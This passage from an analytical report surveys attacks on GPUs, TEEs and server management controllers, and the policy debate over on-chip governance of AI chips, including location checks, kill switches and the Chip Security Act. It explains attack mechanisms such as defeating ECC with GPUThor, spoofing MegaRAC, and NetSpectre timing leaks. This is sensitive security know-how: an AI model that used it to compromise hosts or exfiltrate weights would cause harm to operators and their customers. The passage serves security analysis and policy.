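| GPUBreach | 45 | No | Yes | Control of the host |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes | Yes, with a triple error | Control of the host |

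An RTX A5000 had even more bit flips, about 378,000 per gigabyte. Blacksmith, an attack on the DDR4 memory that ordinary processors use, causes up to 550,000.

A toy code shows why this many flips defeats ECC. Suppose the memory stores each bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If one bit of 0000 flips, the result is 0001, which is closest to 0000, so the hardware corrects it. Two flips give 0011, which is equally far from both, so the hardware can only report an error. Three flips give 0111, which is closest to 1111, so the hardware changes it to 1111 without reporting an error. Nvidia's code uses much less check data, one byte for every 16 bytes, but it failed in the same way.

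With ECC on, the team hammered four banks of an A6000's memory and caused 94 double errors and one triple error. Each double error crashes the GPU, and this happened about once an hour. The GPU also replaces the damaged row with a spare. After 18 hours and nine double errors in one bank, it had run out of spares and marked itself as defective. A malicious customer could wear out a cloud company's cards this way, or an owner could do the same to their own card to claim a free replacement.

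The researchers used the triple error and GPUBreach's driver bugs to take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Double errors were exploitable too, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one, long enough to gain administrator rights, but only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack itself took under two minutes. The team could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because the other vulnerable cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* is therefore wrong to say that the attack worked on all four vulnerable cards with ECC on.

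Nvidia updated its advice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, customers should combine ECC with the IOMMU and watch for unusual numbers of memory errors, and a driver update alone will not solve the problem. A driver update will not fix the memory, but Nvidia can use one to add better checks, which would block the known route to the host when the IOMMU is on.

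### Are data-centre GPUs affected?

Bit-flipping attacks have so far been confirmed only on cards with GDDR6 memory. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports tests on 25 such cards, most of which were vulnerable. GPUThor flipped bits on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, workstation cards that cloud companies also rent out. It failed on the A30, which has HBM, the stacked memory in Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, and on the A10, L4 and L40, data-centre cards without HBM.

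I don't think these failures prove that HBM is safe. The attack patterns were tuned to one kind of GDDR6, and Lin, Qu and colleagues think other memory might need more sophisticated patterns. The newest HBM and GDDR7 chips have built-in error correction, which makes flips harder to see. But built-in error correction has not prevented Rowhammer on ordinary DDR5 memory. The Next Web raises the possibility that GPUThor extends to the A100. The paper makes only the narrower claim that the A100's error correction would not catch a triple error if someone could cause one.

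Lin, Yan and colleagues list the effect of GPUBreach on confidential mode as unknown, and nobody has published a test. The attack may do less damage in this mode because the GPU normally belongs to a single virtual machine, so an attacker would already need to run code for that customer. The mode also stops the GPU's cores from writing to unprotected host memory, which should make it harder to get from the GPU to the host.

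### Bugs in drivers, containers and firmware

Most of the flaws that Nvidia announces are ordinary programming errors, and its driver bulletin of May 2026 is typical. The worst flaw in it, CVE-2026-24187, scores 8.8 out of 10 for severity and is a use-after-free, in which the driver keeps using memory after releasing it. An attacker who fills that memory in the meantime can control what the driver does. A summary by ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi, lists two more flaws that score 7.8. One gives a user improper access to the GPU's resources, and the other is a race condition, in which an attacker changes something after the driver checks it but before the driver uses it.

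MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190*, the official record of the improper-access flaw, says that an attacker needs local access and low privileges, but no action by another user. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) also gives local access as the attack route for the bulletin's flaws. It lists 15 and rates them all low, whereas TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports 14 and calls most of them high-severity. The ratings differ so much partly because it is unclear how much weight to give the need for local access. An attacker with local access to a personal computer has usually compromised it already, but every customer of a shared server has local access.

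A company that maintains GPU servers for a financial firm asked in *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on Nvidia's forum, whether it had to install the patch on machines with no outside connection. Isolation blocks remote attackers but doesn't protect against an employee with an account or a malicious file that someone carries in.

Researchers at the security company Quarkslab found a use-after-free error, CVE-2025-23280, in Nvidia's Linux driver. Nvidia fixed it in October 2025.

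The Container Toolkit has had more serious flaws. In September 2024, Wiz, a cloud security company, disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a race condition with a severity score of 9.0 that let a malicious container image reach the host's files. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, and a second patch followed in February 2025. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, which also scored 9.0. A helper program with administrator rights on the host accepted settings from the container image, and an attacker could use those settings to make the program load their own code. The two attacks don't involve the GPU's hardware and require only that someone run the malicious image. AI cloud services run images for their customers, so they are exposed to both.

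Exploiting flaws in the GPU's own firmware usually requires more access. In November 2021 Nvidia disclosed several flaws in a microcontroller inside its GPUs and Tegra chips. One of them, CVE-2021-23201, let a user with elevated privileges load old, vulnerable microcode and exploit it to produce new microcode that the controller accepted as valid. As with MilanLaunchy on AMD's processors, signature checks did not prevent the attack because the vulnerable code was genuinely signed. One exception to the need for high privileges is CVE-2024-0141, a firmware flaw that Nvidia disclosed in early 2025. It let a customer with ordinary access to a Hopper GPU in Nvidia's eight-GPU servers put the GPU into a faulty state.

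### The mining limiter

An attacker who needs administrator rights poses a modest threat to a careful owner, but the owner has those rights and may want to use them against the manufacturer.

In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed. The company said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent users from removing the limiter. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver without the limiter, and miners kept copies. Nvidia then sold revised cards that did not work with that driver and extended the limiter to other models.

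By the summer of 2021, developers of mining software had recovered about 70 percent of the full speed under the new version of the limiter, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that recovered all of it. Ethereum ended mining that September, so the limiter had worked, at least in part, for most of the time it mattered. The later exploit for the CMP 170HX mining card also restored performance that Nvidia had taken away.

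These are bypasses, which let the person who has the card get more out of it than the manufacturer allowed. GPUBreach is a hijack, in which someone gains control that the owner never gave them. A bypass harms whoever relied on the restriction but usually pleases the owner, who may therefore not want a patch. Owners benefit from an update that prevents a hijack, but miners had good reason to refuse updates that restored the limiter. Those who refused also missed any security fixes in the same drivers.

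The limiter indirectly put owners at some risk. In February 2022, a program advertised as removing it was found to contain malware. The same month, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network, stole company data and demanded that Nvidia drop the limiter. Lapsus$ also leaked certificates that other criminals used to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software. But no one is known to have used the limiter itself to take over a stranger's card.

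Bypassing a governance feature would leave a regulator unable to rely on the chip's reports or limits. An outsider who hijacks the feature could shut down the chip or read its owner's data. Some flaws permit both. For example, an owner who can load their own microcode on a GPU's security processor might use it to remove a limit, and an intruder with the same rights might use it to spy on the next customer.

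## Which of these flaws can be exploited over a network?

Very few of these flaws are enough on their own for an attack over a network. None of the attacks on TEEs and GPUs described so far works for someone who can only send traffic to the server. The relay attack on attested TLS comes closest, but the attacker must first steal a private key.

The table sorts the main attacks by the access they need. It also includes two that do work over a network: one exploits a flaw in MegaRAC, common software for servers' management controllers, and the other, NetSpectre, uses a side channel in a server's response times.

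| Access needed | Attack | What the attacker gains | Patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Network only | MegaRAC flaw (CVE-2024-54085) | Control of the management controller | Yes |
| | NetSpectre | A few bits of memory per hour | Only by changing each vulnerable program |
| 2. Ordinary program or tenant | Foreshadow, basic form | Enclave data | Yes |
| | GPUBreach, GPUThor | Control of the host | No complete fix |
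| | Nvidia Container Toolkit flaws | Access to the host | Yes |
| | Nvidia driver flaw (CVE-2026-24187) | Control of the driver | Yes |
| 3. Operating system or hypervisor | Plundervolt, SGAxe, ÆPIC Leak, Downfall against SGX | Enclave keys | Yes |
| | CacheWarp, StackWarp, Skyfall | Keys; logins with the first two | Yes |
| | Heckler, WeSee | Logins, keys | Yes, in Linux |
| | RMPocalypse | A virtual machine's memory | Yes |
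| | BreakFAST, Staleus | A virtual machine's memory | AMD advisories |
| | TDXRay | Prompts to a language model | No |
| 4. Boot firmware | Fabricked, Mior | A virtual machine's memory | Yes, though Mior's is still reaching server makers |
| | MilanLaunchy with BadFuse | Forged attestation reports | No |
| 5. Physical access | WireTap, TEE.fail | Attestation keys | No |
| | Battering RAM, DDRop | Protected memory | No |

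The table contains 21 attacks on TEEs, counting MilanLaunchy and BadFuse as one. In 16 of them, the attacker starts with control of the operating system, the hypervisor or the boot firmware. TEEs are supposed to withstand such an attacker. An outsider attacking over a network would first have to gain that control.

### From the network to the host

An intruder can break into a host with a stolen administrator password or through an unpatched program. They can then use the attacks at the third level, so a "local" flaw becomes the second step of a remote attack. Severity scores don't reflect this because they rate each flaw separately.

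An attacker can also buy the second level of access from a cloud company, which sells it to anyone who pays. The attacker could then use GPUBreach or a flaw in the Container Toolkit to take control of the host, which would let them attack other customers' TEEs.

This route works best where customers share an operating system, as they do with containers. If each customer has a separate virtual machine with its own GPU and driver, an attacker who takes over the driver controls only their own virtual machine and would need another flaw to escape from it.

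Researchers demonstrated most of these steps separately and on different machines. A real intruder would need one server with all the necessary flaws, and its owner could stop the attack by fixing any one of them.

### The server's management controller

The management controller, which PMFault used against SGX, is a separate computer that runs even when the server is switched off. Administrators use it to remotely restart the server, see its screen and update its firmware. Unlike AMD's security processor or the processors inside a GPU, it is designed to accept network connections.

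AMI supplies its MegaRAC firmware to many server makers. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, in March 2025. MegaRAC can accept requests from its own server without a password, but it identified those requests by an address that the sender could forge. An attacker could therefore pose as the server and create an administrator account.

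The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10 and resembles one that AMI patched in 2023. Eclypsium, which sells tools for finding such weaknesses, counted roughly 1,000 potentially vulnerable controllers on the public internet. AMI released a patch, but each server maker had to include it in its own update, and customers had to take their servers offline to install it.

On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to act. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, this was the first management-controller flaw on the list.

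NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws that the company's security team found in AMI's controller firmware, and nine working exploits. One exploit ran the team's code on the controller during a login attempt, before the controller had checked a password.

The team then used the controller's remote keyboard and screen to change how the server started, which gave them a command line on the host without a password. Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the server, was off on that machine. The team also showed that the controller could write to the flash chip that stores the boot firmware, and used that access to turn Secure Boot off. Someone who takes over such a controller can therefore reach the third level of access and at least part of the fourth.

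The intruder would still need a second attack, such as Fabricked, to break a TEE. MilanLaunchy could take few further steps, because Shen and Qin installed the old firmware through their server's management controller. An intruder who had taken over a similar controller remotely might be able to do the same and then forge attestation reports, although nobody in that study tried to break into the controller.

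AI data centres use the management controllers in Nvidia's DGX H100 servers to monitor GPU temperatures and power consumption. Gu and colleagues list the controller as one way a hostile host could reach a GPU's settings. Such a host could also move a GPU from one virtual machine to another.

Nvidia's confidential mode is supposed to withstand this, but customers who do not use that mode or check attestation have less protection.

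No TEE prevents an attacker from shutting the server down. According to Eclypsium, an intruder could restart a server endlessly, or permanently damage it by raising its voltage. They could also send the same commands to other controllers on the management network. An attacker could thus disable many of the GPUs a company is using to train a large model without breaking any encryption.

Companies are supposed to keep controllers on a separate network, but many servers have one network port that the host and the controller share (Kerner, 2026, *Out of band, out of mind*). If the controller loses its settings, it may request an address on whatever network the port connects to, and its owner may not notice.

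*Lights Out* (Moore, August 2026) reports finding 83,659 management controllers on the public internet. This count excludes apparent decoys, which made up about a fifth of the devices that answered the scan. Moore also used language models to help search 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors for flaws, which produced 123 confirmed findings, 23 of them critical or high in severity.

Most of the findings require a valid password, but four chains of flaws in three vendors' software do not. These chains raised the share of remote-management devices that an attacker could easily take over without a password from 2.0 to 22.9 percent on the internet, and from 8.3 to 29.2 percent on companies' internal networks. Kerner reported that the flaws were largely unpatched when Moore presented them, and that some of the affected devices carried a million dollars of GPU hardware. The following month, *Lights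 Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, open-source controller software that several large vendors use.

An older weakness, published in 2013, is part of the standard that many controllers follow. During login, the controller sends a value calculated from the user's password before the user has proved that they know it. An attacker who gives a valid username can collect this value and test password guesses against it on their own computer. Moore found 24,129 controllers on the internet that still sent such values, and *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reports another team's count of more than 36,000. A strong password helps, but a controller that follows the standard cannot stop sending the value.

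Moore also found that chaining flaws often gave an attacker control of the controller, but that changing its firmware was harder, and reaching the host's memory harder still. An attacker does not always need to go that far, because the controller can normally operate the host's keyboard, switch its power on and off, and choose its start-up disk.

### Side channels over a network

Most side-channel attacks require the attacker to run a program on the target machine. *NetSpectre* (Schwarz, Lipp and colleagues, 2018) showed that network requests can be enough. The attack is a form of Spectre, which makes a program transiently execute code it should have skipped.

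Suppose a server looks up items in a list and first checks that the requested position is within the list. The attacker sends many valid requests, so the processor starts predicting that the check will succeed. The attacker then requests a position far beyond the end of the list, where a secret is stored. Before the check finishes, the processor reads one bit of the secret. If the bit is 1, the processor starts an instruction that uses a unit that calculates with many numbers at once.

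The processor turns this unit off when it is idle, and turning it on takes time. The attacker sends another request that uses the unit and times the reply. A slightly faster reply suggests that the unit was already on, so the bit was probably 1. Network delays vary by much more than this difference, so the attacker has to repeat the measurement many times and average the results.

NetSpectre works only if the server's network-facing software contains code that the attack can exploit. A TEE would offer little protection, because the leak comes from a program that the TEE allows to read the secret.

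*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger signal than NetSpectre, from AMX, a unit for AI calculations in recent Intel server processors. AMX powers down when idle, and waking it can take up to 20,000 processor cycles. The paper reports that this delay was visible over a busy production network where NetSpectre failed. Schwarz's team had made NetSpectre work between virtual machines in Google's cloud, so whether it works may depend on the network. Lenovo released firmware in June 2024 that blocks the most serious forms of GATEBLEED.

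The fastest result needs more than network access. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls a remote attack on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs thousands of customers' scripts inside one process. Cloudflare had removed precise clocks to prevent Spectre attacks, so the attacker's script got the time from another computer. That script ran in the same process as the victim's, so the attack needs the second level of access.

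| Attack | Attacker's position | Bits per hour | Time to read a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetSpectre, between cloud machines | Network only | 3 | 3.6 days |
| NetSpectre, through the cache | Network only | 15 | 17 hours |
| NetSpectre, local network | Network only | 60 | 4.3 hours |
| GATEBLEED | Network only | 240 | 64 minutes |
| Cloudflare Workers | Script in the victim's process | 43,200 | 21 seconds |

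The times in the last column follow from the highest reported rates. They assume that the attacker already knows where the key is and makes no mistakes.

At these rates, an attacker could steal a key but not a large model. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights contains 1.12 trillion bits. Copying it would take over 500,000 years at GATEBLEED's rate and about 3,000 years at the Cloudflare rate. Stealing a key could be much more useful if the attacker already has an encrypted copy of the weights that the key decrypts.

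Slow leaks can also support other attacks. Operating systems place programs at random memory addresses to make them harder to exploit. Schwarz and colleagues could discover those addresses remotely, even with code patterns too weak to leak the data itself.

### Use outside research

Criminals and spies have exploited management controllers for years. Moore lists the JungleSec ransomware, which used them to get into servers in 2018, and iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021. iLOBleed could erase the server's disks, and it survived firmware updates by faking their installation.

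Little is public about the attacks that led to the MegaRAC listing. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* reports that it was unclear who was behind them. Eclypsium suspected groups working for the Chinese government, but this was a guess based on which groups had attacked firmware before.

There is no comparable record for TEEs. The TEE attacks in the table are all researchers' demonstrations, including those against commercial products such as PowerDVD and Secret Network. Cloudflare also found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw in Workers, according to Schwarzl and colleagues. For GPUs, the clearest case outside research is owners removing Nvidia's mining limiter from their own cards.

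The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has used these attacks. Some, such as SGAxe, leave no trace in ordinary logs, and a forged attestation report looks the same as a real one. Often only the host could investigate, and the host may be the attacker.

Attackers may also have had little reason to try, because many servers do not use TEEs and an intruder who controls the host can read their data directly. The incentive could grow as companies put more valuable secrets, such as model weights, in TEEs.

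In March 2025 Eclypsium knew of no attacks that used the MegaRAC flaw, but about three months later CISA had evidence of such attacks.

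## What do critics and defenders of on-chip governance say about attack surface?

Attackers have exploited the management controllers that let administrators run servers remotely. Critics of on-chip governance fear that AI chips will become vulnerable in a similar way if governments require features that report to an outside party or obey its commands. Supporters mainly want such features so that the United States can enforce its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips to China in 2024 and 2025.

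### What the proposals would add to a chip

Two US think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), published the best-known proposals in January 2024. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues examined similar ideas in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Most proposals use one or more of five features.

The first is a location check based on signal timing. A trusted server, say in Singapore, sends a random number to a chip, which signs the number and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 1 millisecond, the signal has travelled at most 300 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. A chip smuggled to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, could not reply in less than 30 milliseconds. Its owner could delay the reply but not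 speed it up. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a long delay would leave a suspiciously wide range of possible locations.

An offline licence, which the owner can load without connecting the chip to the internet, allows a chip to do a fixed amount of computing before it needs a new licence. RAND also proposed limiting which other chips a chip can exchange data with, or how many. Training a large model takes thousands of linked chips, so a smuggler could not use restricted chips for it.

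Workload reports show an outside party what a chip has been computing. O'Gara and colleagues consider reports on how much computing a training run used and how its chips were connected. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes such features, says CNAS would have users report data about their processing to manufacturers.

The most intrusive proposal is remote disabling, often called a kill switch. A related idea is to stop unlicensed chips from starting. US Representative Bill Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he was planning a bill to require both this startup block and chip tracking.

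### How far the critics' claim goes

Most published criticism of on-chip governance is narrower than the critics' strongest claim, which is that every governance feature enlarges the remotely exploitable attack surface. That would mean each feature gives someone who can only send network traffic another way to attack the chip. The claim would have to hold even for an offline licence, and one counterexample would refute it.

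Nvidia comes closest to the strong form of the argument. In August 2025 its security chief set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says "hard-coded, single-point controls" are always a bad idea. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. But Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone. Its argument is therefore about controls built into hardware, and may not apply to a location check, which could run entirely in software.

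The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects to location checks, citing harms that are possible rather than certain. It warns that attackers could learn where the US military and government keep their chips, or use the checks as an entry point to disable them. Old chips might also keep their flaws after the rules and newer chips change.

Hoefer's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also describes a risk of new vulnerabilities. In a law journal note, Shao (2026) wants to balance economic security against cybersecurity risks and offers changes to the proposed law instead of rejecting the idea.

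Companies, trade groups and campaigners have done most of the public arguing. Several academic hardware security specialists co-wrote O'Gara and colleagues' paper, which treats the security of these features as an open research problem. It doesn't endorse the strong claim or say that the features are ready to use.

Many participants have something to gain or lose. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that Nvidia worries about losing foreign customers' trust, and with it market share. Nvidia is also a member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, another opponent, and Hoefer works in government relations. On the other side, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigns for location checks. In ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), GeoComply, a location-technology company that could profit from these checks, urged Congress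 to act. These interests are a reason to look for evidence behind each technical argument, though they don't make any of the arguments wrong.

### A new entry point or existing attestation?

In response to the warning about a new entry point, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* notes that Nvidia's GPUs already support remote attestation. A software update could add location to this process, over the secure channels that customers already use to manage their GPUs. The software would locate a chip to within about 50 miles and could not read its data, slow it down or turn it off. The Action Fund concludes that the update would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities.

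That is a good answer to Nvidia's objection to hardware controls, but only a partial answer to the Center. New software can have its own flaws, which can give an attacker powers the designers never intended. Some owners also don't use remote attestation now, so a compulsory check would add a connection their machines don't have.

Reusing attestation also carries over its weaknesses. The timing check shows only that whatever signed the reply was near the server. If a smuggler extracted the chip's signing key, a small computer left in Singapore could answer every check while the chip ran in Beijing. TEE.fail used a related gap to pass Nvidia's attestation with a genuine report from a GPU in another computer.

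The Center argues both that outsiders could exploit the check (a hijack) and that smugglers could evade it (a bypass). A design that prevents one can make the other easier. The Action Fund says that the chip's owner would control the software. This should reassure honest owners, who could inspect the software and perhaps switch it off, but smugglers who own chips would have the same control. To stop them from faking the result, the designers must keep at least the signing key out of the owner's reach.

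The Action Fund responds to privacy concerns by saying that companies already collect more revealing information. For example, operators record each GPU's power use, which can show when a company is training a model. A hospital can choose whether to share its power readings with a supplier, but it could not refuse a legally required location check. For a secret military site, even a rough location might be more sensitive than power use.

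### The Clipper chip

Nvidia and the Center both cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data. With each conversation, the chip sent an extra block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This block contained the conversation's key, encrypted so that the government could recover it.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the design that let a caller use the chips' encryption as usual while preventing the government from recovering the key. Blaze's *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* explains that the receiving chip would decrypt a conversation only if the extra block had a valid checksum, a short number for detecting errors. The checksum was 16 bits long, so about one random block in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, would pass, and a caller could try random blocks until one worked. The Center says that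 the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the government's backdoor, but that is not the flaw the paper describes.

The flaw Blaze found let users evade the government but did not let strangers listen in, so it is better evidence that owners can bypass a compulsory feature than that outsiders can hijack it. Experts at the time also feared that outsiders would exploit the backdoor. Few people ever depended on the chip, since only one commercial phone included it.

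The Action Fund gives three reasons why the comparison fails for location checks:

- Clipper needed new hardware, while a location check can be a software update.
- Clipper gave the government access to what people said, while a location check does not read the chip's data.
- Clipper was a classified programme with secret algorithms, while companies would run location checks openly and inform the government only about problems.

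These differences are real but apply less well to the other proposals. Licences and limits on chip-to-chip links may need new hardware. Workload reports would reveal something about what the owner is computing, and remote disabling would give an outsider direct control over the chip. A licensing authority would also hold a secret key for signing licences, and anyone who stole it could issue licences to smugglers. As with Clipper, the scheme would depend on a few central secrets, although a stolen signing key would not reveal anyone's data.

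### Untested technology, or already in use?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster, a politician who supports the requirements, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions with him that the company could of course do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, so Foster's account is the only evidence that they said it.

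There is better evidence that location checks are feasible. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a working prototype that a small team of software engineers built on an H100 in a few weeks, using existing software.

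Nvidia has since deployed its own system, Fleet Intelligence, which is software that monitors GPUs for their owners. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server data and communication delays to assess where the GPUs are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that it already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs.

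The system's use on 100,000 GPUs makes it hard to argue that location checks can't be built. Nvidia's distinction between compulsory controls and optional software is also less clear now, because these customers can no longer choose whether to use the software. But the deployment does not show how well the system would withstand a smuggler who tried to fool it or an intruder who attacked the software. Nvidia had earlier declined to say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

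Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, required any method of locating chips to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timing checks met all four criteria. The other methods, including satellite positioning and video inspections, all fell short on security. The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more smuggled chips per dollar than timing checks in any of them.

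CSET's findings indicate that at least some location checks are secure enough to use. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in timing checks and expects them to give investigators leads, not to stop smuggling altogether. The Center points out that even an accurate location may not show who owns a server, since one in Singapore could belong to Google or to a shell company training models for China.

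### The Chip Security Act

The argument in Congress is mainly about the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. It would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use a "chip security mechanism" to verify that the chips had not gone to a forbidden country.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original bill with the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman, who wants faster action, suspects that industry pressure led to the longer deadlines.

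| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring a mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Deadline for reporting rules | 180 days | One year |
| Study of "enhanced" mechanisms due | One year | Two years |
| After the study | The Commerce Department must require those it finds appropriate | It may require them, within two years |

The committee defines a mechanism to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic inspections at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among them. If it chose inspections, exporters could comply without adding anything to the chip, so the critics' claim about attack surface would not apply.

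The reporting duty has become broader. The Center described an earlier version under which companies would alert the government if they had credible information that someone had moved or tampered with a chip. The Action Fund relies on the requirement for credible information when it dismisses fears of government surveillance. In the March version, companies must report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. A company might therefore have to report an honest customer who had a long network failure.

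The original Senate bill directed the government to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which critics understood as a kill switch. A later version, which the Action Fund quotes, rules out reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, and gives kill switches and geofencing as examples. The Action Fund calls this an explicit ban, but read literally, the clause only means that the Act does not require a kill switch, not that it forbids chipmakers to install one. It is less clear whether the Commerce Department could later require one as an enhanced mechanism.

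CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes stronger safeguards in a draft of the bill, which would prohibit features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The draft would also require the Secretary of Commerce to ensure that the required mechanisms did not introduce exploitable vulnerabilities. CSIS qualifies this with "in theory", which is reasonable because AMD and Intel have repeatedly had to fix security features they had believed sound, and a government department would probably find such flaws no more easily.

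By December 2026 the Act was close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Chow (2026) reported on the plan to include it with two other measures against China in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. In November, news reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers and advocates told The Straits Times that the reports made new chip laws more likely (*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, 2026).

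Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the three measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last they needed to join the defence bill. Congress had not published the final text by 4 December, so its wording on kill switches and vulnerabilities could still change.

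Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip could not connect until someone had verified the licence. A fault in the licensing system, or an attack on it, could then stop a chip from working, whereas a location check only reports where the chip is.

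## Does every added feature enlarge the attack surface?

In everyday usage, Foster's licence and a location check both enlarge a chip's attack surface because both add something to the chip. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can send input to a system or take output from it. Computer scientists have a more precise definition that also accounts for how much damage an attacker could do at each point and how hard it is to reach.

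### How to measure an attack surface

Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed comparing two versions of a program by the opportunities they give an attacker, instead of by the number of known bugs. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, developed this into a measure that covers three kinds of resource:

- Entry and exit points, which are the functions that take in data from outside or send it out.
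- Channels, such as network ports.
- Untrusted data items, such as files that an attacker can change and the system later reads.

In a server's management controller, examples would be the function that checks passwords, the network port, and a firmware file that an administrator uploads.

Each resource counts for more if an attacker could do more damage with it, and for less if using it takes more effort:

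contribution = damage potential / effort

A function's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the attacker's effort depends on the access rights needed to call it. Suppose a function runs with administrator rights, scoring 5 for damage, and anyone on the network can call it, scoring 1 for effort. It contributes 5/1 = 5 to the attack surface. If callers first need an administrator's password, the effort might rise to 5 and the contribution fall to 1, even though the function does the same thing as before.

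Mobility Engineering's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System* reports a proof that a larger attack surface gives the same attacker more potential attacks. That supports the critics' intuition, but a potential attack is not a flaw, and a bug-free function adds as much to the measured attack surface as a badly written one.

The attack surface also depends on the attacker. Someone who can only send network traffic cannot use an entry point open only to the hypervisor, so that entry point is not part of the remotely exploitable attack surface.

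The critics' strongest claim is alarming only if every governance feature adds code, a stranger can reach that code over a network, and a flaw in it would do serious harm.

### Live migration on Intel TDX

The best evidence that new features bring serious flaws comes from three reviews of Intel TDX that outside researchers carried out with Intel. Google reviewed version 1.0 before its release. Microsoft and then Google reviewed version 1.5, which added live migration.

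Live migration moves a running virtual machine to another server, so that a cloud company can repair or update the first one without interrupting its customers. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor copies the memory across. Under TDX, the hypervisor must not see that memory, so Intel had to add encryption, key exchange, and a helper virtual machine on each server to check the other server. According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, version 1.5 of the TDX module added 34,862 lines of code, mainly for live migration and for running one virtual machine inside another.

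Aktas, Cohen and colleagues (2023) examined 81 possible lines of attack in the first review, *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*. The worst flaw was in the code that loads TDX, which mishandled interrupts when it finished and so let untrusted code run with the loader's privileges. Intel fixed the implementation flaws before the release. The reviewers also criticised Intel for running all its signed start-up modules in the same privileged mode, because a flaw in any one could compromise the others, including those unrelated to TDX.

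*Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) examines 29 lines of attack on version 1.5 and concentrates on that version's new features. Google's second review took place in 2025 and appeared in February 2026.

| | Google, 2023 | Microsoft, 2024 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDX version | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
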